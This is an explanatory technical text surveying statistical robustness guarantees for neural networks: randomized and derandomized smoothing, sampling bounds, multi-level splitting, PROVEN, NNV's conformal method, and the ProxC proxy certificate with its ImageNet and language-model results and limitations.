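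The error limit also requires the samples to be independent and come from the right distribution. Voráček and Hein give an extreme counterexample, a classifier that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards. CERTIFY would certify class 0, but the classifier would later predict class 1. The theorem does not cover networks that remember earlier inputs or adapt to them.

Computers usually produce noise with a pseudo-random generator, which calculates a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting seed. Standard software converts these numbers into normal noise with floating-point operations, so the result only approximates a normal distribution. Voráček and Hein know of no attack on smoothing that exploits this step, but they cite Mironov's attack on differential privacy, which exploited the way software generated a different kind of noise. Their own procedure avoids normal noise generators,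 but it still assumes a source of fair coin flips, which exact arithmetic cannot provide.

The certifier must also choose the noise independently of the network. If a supplier knows the seed, it can train a network to return the desired class on those 100,000 noisy copies and behave differently on all others. The bound is then meaningless, even if the random number generator passes every statistical test. An auditor can prevent this by drawing the noise only after the supplier has handed over the final network. If the auditor reuses noise, it has to stay secret from anyone who can still change the network.

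### Smoothing without sampling

If the noise can take only a few values, the certifier can try them all and calculate the class probabilities exactly, with no sampling error and no α. Voráček credits this method, called derandomized smoothing, to Levine and Feizi, who used it in 2020 against patch attacks and in 2021 for distance measured as the sum of the absolute changes.

In a patch attack, the adversary may change anything inside a small region of the image, for example by placing a sticker on a road sign. Suppose an image is 32 pixels wide and the base network receives only a vertical band four pixels wide, with the rest blanked out. The band has 32 possible positions if it wraps around at the edge. The smoothed classifier runs the base network on all 32 positions and returns the class with the most votes.

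A patch five pixels wide can overlap at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of these bands. At worst, the adversary moves eight votes from the leading class to one rival, which reduces the lead by 16. If the vote is 25 to 7, the leading class still wins by 17 to 15, wherever the patch is and whatever it contains. The certificate is sound in the strict sense, provided the network always gives the same output for the same band. Computing it takes 32 runs of the network instead of 100,000.

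To certify against a limit on the sum of absolute changes, the certifier can round each colour value to a randomly positioned grid with cells w steps wide. Changing a value by d steps, where d is at most w, moves it into a different cell for exactly d of the w possible grid positions. The chance that any rounded value in the image changes is therefore at most the sum of the absolute changes divided by w. This bound still holds if a single random shift moves all the grids together, so the certifier only has to try w cases. If the classifier picks the top class in a share pA of those cases and the runner-up in a share pB, the prediction can't change as long as the absolute changes add up to less than w(pA − pB)/2 steps.

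Both methods work because a single random choice determines the noise for the whole image. CERTIFY draws normal noise independently for each number, and even if each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image could take only two noise values, there would be 2³⁰⁷² combinations to try. Derandomized smoothing therefore needs noise designed for a particular kind of perturbation, and the two certificates above don't replace CERTIFY's guarantee for straight-line distance. The grid method also needs inputs in whole steps, as in digital images. Neither method is complete. For example, a vote of 20 to 12 gets no certificate against the patch even if no patch could change the result.

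## Statistical guarantees about random perturbations

A smoothing certificate is computed from random noise but covers every perturbation within the radius. Other statistical methods guarantee only that a perturbation drawn from a chosen probability distribution over the perturbation set will rarely change the prediction. Researchers call this property probabilistic robustness.

Let q be the probability that a random perturbation changes the prediction. If perturbations are drawn uniformly, q is the fraction of the perturbation set made up of counterexamples. Probabilistic robustness requires q to be at most some small tolerance t, whereas ordinary robustness requires that there are no counterexamples.

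### What a clean sample proves

The simplest method draws n random perturbations and runs the network on each. If the failing share is q, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance is below α whenever q is above 1 − α^(1/n). So if no sample fails, the method can claim

q ≤ 1 − α^(1/n),

and the probability of making this claim wrongly is at most α. It is the Clopper–Pearson bound again, applied to the network itself instead of a smoothed classifier. For n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, the failing share is at most 0.069%, or about one perturbation in 1,450.

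The 0.1% is the chance that the sample was misleading, while the 0.069% is the failure rate that the claim allows even if the sample was not misleading. A smoothing certificate has only the first kind of error.

Consider a network whose margin is

h(x) = 0.5 − 1000 × ReLU(0.001 − |x − 0.7|), for x between −1 and 1.

The margin is 0.5 almost everywhere, including at the original input x = 0, but it falls to −0.5 in a narrow dip around x = 0.7. It is negative between 0.6995 and 0.7005, which is 0.05% of the interval.

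| Samples drawn | Limit on the failing share if none fails (α = 0.001) | Chance that all of them miss the failing region |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.69% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 0.069% | 0.67% |
| 100,000 | 0.0069% | practically zero |

With 1,000 samples, the method will therefore usually find no failure and certify that at most 0.69% of perturbations fail. This is true, since only 0.05% fail, but the input is not robust. An adversary who knows the weights, or an exact solver, can find the failure at x = 0.7 directly.

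The claim is a false certificate if it is read as a proof of robustness. Lowering α doesn't help, because it only raises the limit on the share of perturbations that fail, and the samples still miss the dip 61% of the time. Taking 100,000 samples would reveal this dip but not one a thousand times narrower, and no finite number of samples lowers the limit to zero.

### Why noise misses what an attacker finds

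In high dimensions, even a very simple network can have the same problem without a contrived dip. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each of which may change by up to 0.1, and the margin is 10 minus the sum of the changes. An attacker can change the prediction by raising every pixel by 0.0128, about an eighth of the limit.

Now suppose each pixel changes independently and uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. Most of the increases and decreases cancel, so their sum is typically around 1.6 in size. The probability that it exceeds 10 is about three in ten billion. Kumar and colleagues used the same cancellation to show why smoothing gives weak guarantees for changes measured pixel by pixel.

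Random testing would need more than three billion samples on average to find one failure. Stopping after 10,000 samples with no failures would give a valid upper bound of 0.069% on the failing share, which is more than two million times the true value.

### Estimating very rare failures

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate such small probabilities without billions of runs. They wanted a measure that stays informative when a network has counterexamples, because an ordinary verifier can then report only that the property is false. Their method adapts multi-level splitting, an established technique for rare events, which breaks one very unlikely event into a series of moderately unlikely ones. A typical version works like this:

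1. Draw 1,000 random perturbations and compute the margin at each.
2. Find the level that separates the lowest tenth of the margins from the rest, and discard every point above it.
3. Copy the remaining points until there are 1,000 again. Move each copy around at random, in a way that respects the original distribution and never takes it back above the level.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the level would fall below zero. Then count the share of points with a negative margin.

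Each round multiplies the probability by one tenth, so nine rounds in the 784-pixel example would reduce it to one in a billion. About 28% of the points would then have a negative margin. Multiplying one in a billion by 28% gives about three in ten billion, which is the correct answer.

Webb and colleagues report that the method could emulate formal verification on benchmark problems, and that it scaled to larger networks while estimating the failure probability accurately. Any point it finds with a negative margin is a counterexample, but if it finds none, the user has only a statistical estimate, as Webb and colleagues acknowledge.

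That estimate has no strict error limit like α. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) criticise the method for this in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*. Splitting depends on margins getting lower towards the failures. In the dip network they don't, because the margin is exactly 0.5 outside a region that covers 0.1% of the interval. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 starting points is in that region. All the margins are then equal, so the method has no lowest tenth to keep and no guide to where the failures are.

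### PROVEN: linear bounds with a probability attached

It is also possible to prove a limit on the failing share without drawing any samples. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, start from the linear bounds that verifiers such as Fast-Lin and CROWN already compute. Wherever a linear lower bound is positive, the margin is positive too, so

P(margin > 0) ≥ P(linear lower bound > 0).

The right-hand side is manageable because a linear function of the noise is a weighted sum. Weng and colleagues give formulas for normal noise and for bounded noise that affects each pixel independently.

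DeepPoly's lower bound for the 0.6 network, 0.1 − x/2, was too low to certify it at radius 1. But if x is uniform between −1 and 1, the bound is positive whenever x is below 0.2, so at least 60% of perturbations must keep the prediction. In fact, they all do. The best line for the worst case can be useless for a statistical guarantee. Changing the slope of one lower line raised DeepPoly's worst-case bound to −0.15, but the new bound has that value for every x, so it guarantees 0%.

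In experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, tolerating a failing share of 0.01% increased the certified radius by up to 78.9% on small networks and 32.8% on large ones, compared with the worst-case radius, with negligible extra computation. The 0.01% is the share of noise that may change the prediction, not the risk of a wrong certificate, although Weng and colleagues describe it as a 99.99% confidence level. Their theorem has no sampling error, so the limit on the failing share holds with certainty for the given distribution.

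The gain is small compared with what the 784-pixel example suggests, where tolerating a 0.01% failure probability raises the radius from about 0.013 in the worst case to about 0.17, a factor of 13. The margin in that example is linear, so a linear bound can match it exactly. But in a network with ReLUs, the bound must hold at every point of the perturbation set, including corners that random noise almost never reaches, and it loosens as the set grows.

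Anderson and Sojoudi's results support this explanation. Their method uses no linear bounds. It draws N random perturbations and certifies the input if the lowest margin among them isn't negative, with

N ≥ (2/t) × (ln(1/α) + 1).

For t = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, this takes about 25,000 samples, compared with about 11,500 under the formula for a clean sample. On fully connected digit classifiers with ReLUs, the method's certified radii were 7 to 44 times those of PROVEN at the same tolerance. On randomly generated linear classifiers, the two methods gave similar radii, as expected if loose linear bounds cause the difference.

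These radii are averages over ten images, each tested against one randomly chosen rival class. The search for the largest radius runs the test several times, so by the union bound the risk of an invalid result could be as high as α times the number of radii tried, which is still small for α = 0.00001. The larger radii don't make the networks more robust against an attacker, because a set with a radius 44 times as large may contain many counterexamples if random noise rarely produces them.

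### The conformal method in NNV

NNV, one of the verifiers in VNN-COMP, normally computes a set that contains every possible output of a network, either exactly or with a relaxation. For larger networks, its developers added a method based on conformal prediction. They state, in a description reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, that this method scales better but can provide "only probabilistic guarantees".

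The method comes from Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*. A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, for example as sky, tree or pedestrian. Certifying each pixel separately doesn't work well, because the error probabilities add up. With 100,000 pixels and an error probability of 0.1% each, the union bound gives 100, which says nothing. The method therefore bounds the entire output at once:

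1. Draw random perturbations of the image and train a small ReLU network to imitate the large one on them.
2. Compute, with a deterministic method, a set that contains every output of the small network over the whole perturbation set.
3. Draw m fresh perturbations and give each a score for how much the two networks' outputs differ. Sort the scores and take the ℓ-th smallest as a limit, where ℓ is m or a little less.
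4. Enlarge the set from step 2 by an amount based on this limit.
5. Call a pixel robust if its original label has the highest score throughout the enlarged set.

The second step covers every perturbation but concerns only the small network. What connects it to the large network is the third step, which uses random samples. The resulting guarantee has two levels. With a chosen confidence, at least a share 1 − t of the perturbations drawn from the same distribution give an output inside the set. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, give the confidence as

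1 − P(at most m − ℓ of m samples exceed the limit, if each does so with probability t).

They write this probability with the beta distribution, which gives the same number. If ℓ = m, the confidence is 1 − (1 − t)ᵐ, the same formula as for a clean sample, so 10,000 samples again give t = 0.069% at 99.9% confidence. If ℓ = 9,990, the method leaves out the ten largest scores, and t rises to about 0.24%.

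Ignoring outliers keeps the set small, but some of them may be counterexamples. If the method runs on the dip network with m = 10,000 and ℓ = 9,990, and the small network always returns 0.5, an average of five samples have a negative margin. In almost 99% of runs, at most ten do, so the method discards them all and certifies the input. The guarantee that at most 0.24% of perturbations fall outside the set is correct, even though the method has drawn several counterexamples.

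The 2025 follow-up paper removes the small network, which is hard to train when many pixels can change and may imitate the large network badly. NNV also often runs out of memory when computing the small network's outputs. The paper instead encloses sampled outputs of the large network in a convex set and adds a "clipping block" to the end of that network to keep the clipped outputs within the set. Calibration then measures the difference between the original and clipped outputs. The guarantee takes the same form as before.

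Hashemi and colleagues use "robust" for both a worst-case claim and a probabilistic one. They define a pixel as robust if its label stays the same under all allowed perturbations, but their procedure calls a pixel robust using a set that is guaranteed to contain the output only for most random perturbations.

VNN-COMP's questions are about the worst case, and its scoring rules do not include an answer such as "holds for 99.9% of perturbations". The conformal method alone justifies only "unknown" on these questions. If a tool answers "robust" based on this method, the answer is unsound in the same sense as a "robust" answer from SobolBox, although the conformal method at least quantifies its guarantee.

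NNV also tries other methods, beginning with a random search for counterexamples. Under lenient checking in 2025, it had 19 wrong answers, which matches the fall in its credited certificates from 747 to 728. The competition's totals don't separate certificates by method, so they don't link the 19 to the conformal method, and rounding may account for some of them. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues credited NNV with 1,028 certificates and its successor n2v with 632. No other entrant refuted any of these, but other tools may also miss a counterexample that random samples miss.

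### Sensor noise and attackers

A probabilistic guarantee may be more useful than a worst-case one for a camera with a noisy sensor, because nobody chooses the noise to cause harm and the worst case may practically never occur. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2021), in *Statistically robust neural network classification*, argue that worst-case measures aren't appropriate when perturbations arise by chance, and propose a probabilistic measure to complement them. Weng and colleagues give data rounding, preprocessing and background noise as examples of such cases.

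Anderson and Sojoudi note that the worst-case claim is often false in these situations. A verifier that refutes it gives the user little to act on. The 784-pixel network is not robust at radius 0.1, but at 30 images per second, independent noise would cause a failure about once every four years. Random noise can still be dangerous. Weng and colleagues cite experiments in which it fooled well-known image classifiers, including Google's Cloud Vision service.

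The tolerance has to suit the application. At 30 images per second, a failure rate of 0.069% allows a failure every 48 seconds. Reducing this to one a year would require a limit of about one in a billion, which would take about 6.5 billion samples without a failure at α = 0.001.

The claim also holds only for the chosen distribution. Suppose the changes to the 784 pixels come from the lighting, so that every pixel brightens or darkens by the same amount, drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. Each pixel's change, taken alone, has the same distribution as before, but the changes no longer cancel. The prediction changes whenever the amount is above 0.0128, which happens 44% of the time. A certificate for independent noise would still be correct, but it would not reveal this failure.

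*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) similarly objects that methods which assume a specific input distribution may not suit safety-critical applications. It applies this objection to the methods of both Webb and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues, but only Webb and colleagues' method depends on the assumption, because in Cohen and colleagues' randomized smoothing the user adds the noise.

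An attacker doesn't draw perturbations from a distribution fixed in advance. In the 784-pixel example, the attacker needs one calculation to find a perturbation that random noise would take years to produce. An upper bound on the share of perturbations that fail, however small, therefore gives no protection against an attacker unless the bound is zero and the network has no isolated counterexamples.

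## ProxC, a certificate whose error rate is averaged over inputs

A statistical guarantee can average its error rate over inputs and still cover every perturbation an attacker might choose. Zargarbashi and colleagues take this approach in ProxC, short for "proxy certificate". ProxC runs randomized smoothing only on a small calibration set and uses the results to tune the proxy, a test that takes much less compute. The proxy then determines which inputs to certify.

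In their experiments, the proxy adds noise to the input once, runs the network on the noisy copy and approves if the score of the predicted class is above a threshold λ. A high score proves nothing about robustness, so the proxy sometimes makes a false approval. This means that an adversary has flipped the prediction and the proxy certifies the altered input anyway. ProxC guarantees that

P(the adversary flips the prediction and the proxy approves) ≤ α,

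with α usually set to 5%. This is a marginal guarantee, because the probability is an average over future inputs. Smoothing's guarantee is pointwise, since its α limits the risk for each input separately.

### Conformal risk control

ProxC chooses λ by conformal risk control, a general method for keeping an average loss below a limit. It needs n calibration inputs that are exchangeable with the future input, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source qualify, as long as the network didn't train on any of them. Each input has a loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as λ rises. The method picks the smallest λ for which

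1 + L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) ≤ (n + 1)α.

The 1 stands for the future input's loss, which is unknown and could be as high as 1. To see why the rule works, suppose we knew that loss too and chose the smallest λ that kept the sum of all n + 1 losses within (n + 1)α. Their average would be at most α, and because the inputs are exchangeable, the future input's expected loss would be too. The real rule sets that loss to 1, so its λ is at least as high. A higher λ can't increase the loss, so the bound still holds. The theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) takes the expectation over both the calibration data and the future input.

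For ProxC, the loss should be 1 when the proxy makes a false approval. Checking whether an adversary could flip a prediction would mean solving the certification problem, so ProxC instead counts every approval of a calibration input that smoothing does not certify. If smoothing certifies the original input, no perturbation within the radius can flip the prediction, so an approval can't be false. The count can only overestimate false approvals, because some of the inputs that smoothing does not certify are robust.

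Suppose smoothing certifies 350 of 499 calibration photographs and refuses the other 149. If future photographs arrived unaltered, the losses could total up to 500 × 0.05 = 25. The rule reserves one unit of loss for the future photograph, so the proxy may approve 24 of the 149 refused photographs, and λ is the 25th-highest score among them. A future photograph then has a loss of 1 only if smoothing would refuse it and its score is among the 25 highest of all the refused photographs, including itself. The chance of that is 25/500, or 5%.

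### From clean inputs to attacked ones

An attacked photograph is no longer exchangeable with the calibration photographs. ProxC handles this with an argument from *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025). That paper used the argument for conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels and limits how often the set misses the right one.

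The proxy sees a noisy copy of every input, so the smoothing theorem applies to its approvals. Let β be the chance that it approves a noisy copy of the original input. Anywhere within distance r of that input, the chance of approval is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) + r/σ).

For r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, this turns 2.7% into 5%. ProxC therefore calibrates to a limit of 2.7% instead of 5%.

β differs between inputs, and calibration controls only its average. The formula, plotted against β, is a curve that bends downwards, so by Jensen's inequality, applying it to each input's β and then averaging gives at most the value obtained by applying it to the average β. So if the average is at most 2.7% on clean inputs, it is at most 5% even when an adversary attacks every input in the worst possible way.

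In the example, the losses may now total at most 500 × 0.027 = 13.5. The proxy can approve at most 12 of the refused photographs, so λ rises to the 13th-highest score. The chance of a loss is 13/500, or 2.6%, on unaltered photographs and at most 4.8% under attack.

This correction is often too pessimistic. For example, if the proxy always approves 2.6% of the inputs and never approves the rest, the adversary can't raise any input's chance of approval, and the average stays at 2.6%. A variant called ProxC-H estimates β separately for each calibration input, from up to 20,000 noisy copies, and averages the individual limits. The extra work happens only once, before deployment.

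The noise must be fresh for every query, and the adversary must not know it in advance. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) note that an adversary can break the guarantee if the noise is fixed.

Smoothing's certificates on the calibration set can also be wrong. Allowing for this raises the overall limit from 5% to at most 5.1%.

### ImageNet at radius 0.14

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested ProxC on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, α = 0.05 and σ = 0.5. A pass is one run of the network on one image.

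| Method | Guarantee | Images certified | Measured error | Passes for the certificate | Passes in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | pointwise | 70.06% | not measured | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | marginal | 56.11% | 2.29% | 1 | 51 |
| ProxC with fallback | marginal | 72.35% | 2.29% | 779 | 829 |

The paper gives two speedups for ProxC, 1,950 times and 39 times, which describe the same system. The first counts only the certificate, which takes one pass instead of 1,950. The second also counts predicting the class, which ProxC does as smoothing does, by a vote over 50 noisy copies. The total falls from 2,000 passes to 51, so a user would notice a speedup of 39 times. Another variant, ProxC-A, takes both the class and the approval from the same noisy copy and needs only one pass in all. However, its guarantee covers a prediction that can change from one draw of the noise to the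 next.

The fallback version runs smoothing on every image the proxy rejects. It certifies 72.35% of images, compared with 70.06% for smoothing alone. The extra 2.29% are all images that the proxy approves but smoothing would not certify. The fallback does not catch false approvals, because it runs smoothing only on the rejected images.

The "measured error" in this sum is the share of images that the proxy approved but smoothing did not certify. Some of these images may be robust, so the true rate of false approvals could be much lower.

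The figure of 829 passes is based on the proxy rejecting 39.9% of the images. But if it certifies 56.11%, it rejects 43.89%, so the total would be about 907 passes and the speedup 2.2 instead of 2.4.

Smoothing can also be faster than in this comparison if it stops sampling early, as Voráček's betting method does while keeping the pointwise guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues regard such methods as complementary because they would also speed up the fallback.

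ProxC alone compares well with deterministic certifiers. It approves and correctly classifies 48.53% of the images, compared with 41.2% for LipNeXt, a Lipschitz-based network with two billion parameters. Even if all of the 2.29% were false approvals of correctly classified images, ProxC's figure would still be 46.24%. But LipNeXt's certificates are pointwise, and it needs only one pass in total.

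ProxC's advantage shrinks as the radius grows:

| Radius | Limit used in calibration | Certified by smoothing | Certified by ProxC alone | Measured error | Speedup with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 78.79% | 72.88% | 4.17% | 3.8 |
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 70.06% | 56.11% | 2.29% | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 64.91% | 46.29% | 1.25% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.41% | 54.65% | 29.01% | 0.26% | 1.3 |

At radius 0.5, the losses of 499 calibration images and the future image may total at most 500 × 0.0041, or about 2. After reserving one unit for the future image, the proxy can approve just one refused image. At radius 0.75, the limit on the average loss is about 0.08%, so the reserved unit alone exceeds the allowed total unless there are at least about 1,200 calibration images. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 200 to 500, so the proxy certified nothing. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control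 via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) points out that the loss on the future input may be much smaller than the worst case this reserve assumes, and proposes a way to improve the rule.

ProxC-H certifies more images than ordinary ProxC at large radii. On a vision transformer, it certified 49.8% of the images at radius 0.5, compared with 37.5% for ordinary ProxC and 68.4% for smoothing. At radius 0.75, it certified 38.9%, while ordinary ProxC certified none.

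### The language-model results

According to the paper's abstract, the method also gives efficient guarantees for language models. The supporting experiment uses the language model RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned to sort news articles into four topics, and doesn't test models that generate text. The adversary may insert a few tokens (words or parts of words), and smoothing deletes tokens at random instead of adding normally distributed noise.

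| Tokens inserted | Certified by smoothing | Certified by ProxC | Approved by ProxC but refused by smoothing | The same, as a share of ProxC's approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% | 4.5% | 6% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% | 4.1% | 9% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% | 3.7% | 15% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 10.3% | 3.7% | 36% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 73% |

The measured error stays below the guaranteed 5% throughout. But at five insertions, the proxy approves only 4.5% of the articles, so the guarantee would hold even if every approval were false. Smoothing did not certify almost three quarters of the approved articles. Some of these may still be robust to insertions, because smoothing had to certify them against deletions and substitutions as well.

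ProxC's α limits false approvals as a share of all inputs, but someone who receives an approval wants to know what share of approvals are false. Standard conformal risk control can't limit the share of approvals that are false directly, because raising λ removes correct approvals as well as false ones and so can increase that share. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to losses that can rise as well as fall, provided the calibration procedure is sufficiently stable. ProxC doesn't use this extension.

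### What the average can hide

A marginal guarantee allows errors to concentrate in one group of inputs. If 3% of a system's images come from one hospital and the proxy falsely approves all of them, the overall error rate can still be only 3%. Smoothing's pointwise guarantee rules this out because its error limit applies to each image.

Zargarbashi and colleagues measured how evenly the errors were spread across classes of unaltered CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.12, where the calibration limit is 2.97%. The proxy approved 2.80% of all the images even though smoothing did not certify them. This rate exceeded the limit in four of the ten classes and was highest for trucks, at 3.46%. The classes differ more when only approved images are counted, since smoothing did not certify about 12% of the approved cats and deer, but under 4% of the approved ships. The unsupported approvals were most common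 just above the threshold, so a user could be more suspicious of approvals in that range.

On ImageNet at the same radius, the rate was 4.28% in the worst 100 classes and zero in the best 100. The test used only 2,048 images for 1,000 classes, about two per class, so much of this difference could be due to chance.

Calibrating a separate threshold for each class would control the error within each class but would need far more data. At radius 0.25, the proxy can't approve any input with fewer than 62 calibration images. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that means at least 62,000 images, each requiring 2,000 passes.

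The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, but a deployed system uses only one. In a test with 500 calibration images and radius 0, the average error over 500 random calibration sets was 5.00%, equal to the limit, with a standard deviation of 0.93 percentage points. Nearly half of such sets therefore give an error above 5%, and a system calibrated on one of them keeps the higher error rate until it is recalibrated. With 5,000 images, the standard deviation falls to 0.45 points.

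Exchangeability fails if the inputs change after calibration. Suppose the false-approval rate is 1% for daytime photographs and 15% for night ones. If a tenth of the photographs are taken at night, the average is 2.4%. If that share rises to 60% in winter, the average becomes 9.4%, although neither the network nor the proxy has changed. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends conformal risk control to data that aren't exchangeable. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest recalibrating on a few recent inputs, which need no labels. Those inputs must be clean, however, and a system under attack may not be able to tell which ones are.

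### An attacker who chooses the input

Zargarbashi and colleagues argue that certifying every input separately is wasteful because most inputs are not adversarial. The guarantee doesn't depend on that premise, so the 5% limit holds even if an adversary who knows the network's weights perturbs every input in the worst way.

But the limit assumes that the attacker does not influence which clean inputs arrive. Suppose a system handles 1,000 photographs and, for 30 of them, some perturbation flips the prediction and always passes the proxy's check. An attacker given a random photograph succeeds at most 3% of the time. An attacker who can choose the photograph can test perturbations on a private copy of the network, find one of the 30 and succeed every time. Both cases are compatible with the guarantee, because the second attacker has changed the distribution of inputs.

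Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If the proxy approves a particular altered photograph 10% of the time, submitting it ten times gives a 65% chance of at least one approval. The marginal guarantee allows a few inputs to have approval rates this high or higher.

The paper's test under attack doesn't show how serious this is. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, the measured error was 0.69% on images altered by an attack designed to break randomized smoothing. Someone attacking ProxC would also need to keep the proxy's score high, and the paper doesn't say that the attack was designed to do this. The 0.69% is also an average over test images, so it doesn't show how well an attacker could do by picking the weakest ones.

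Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend ProxC only where some errors are tolerable, such as auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness or processing large volumes of content. The guarantee suits an audit well, because an audit estimates how many images in a fixed collection are robust and nobody selects the images to cause errors. It suits content processing less well if the public supplies the content, because someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can choose which picture to upload, how to alter it and how often to try.
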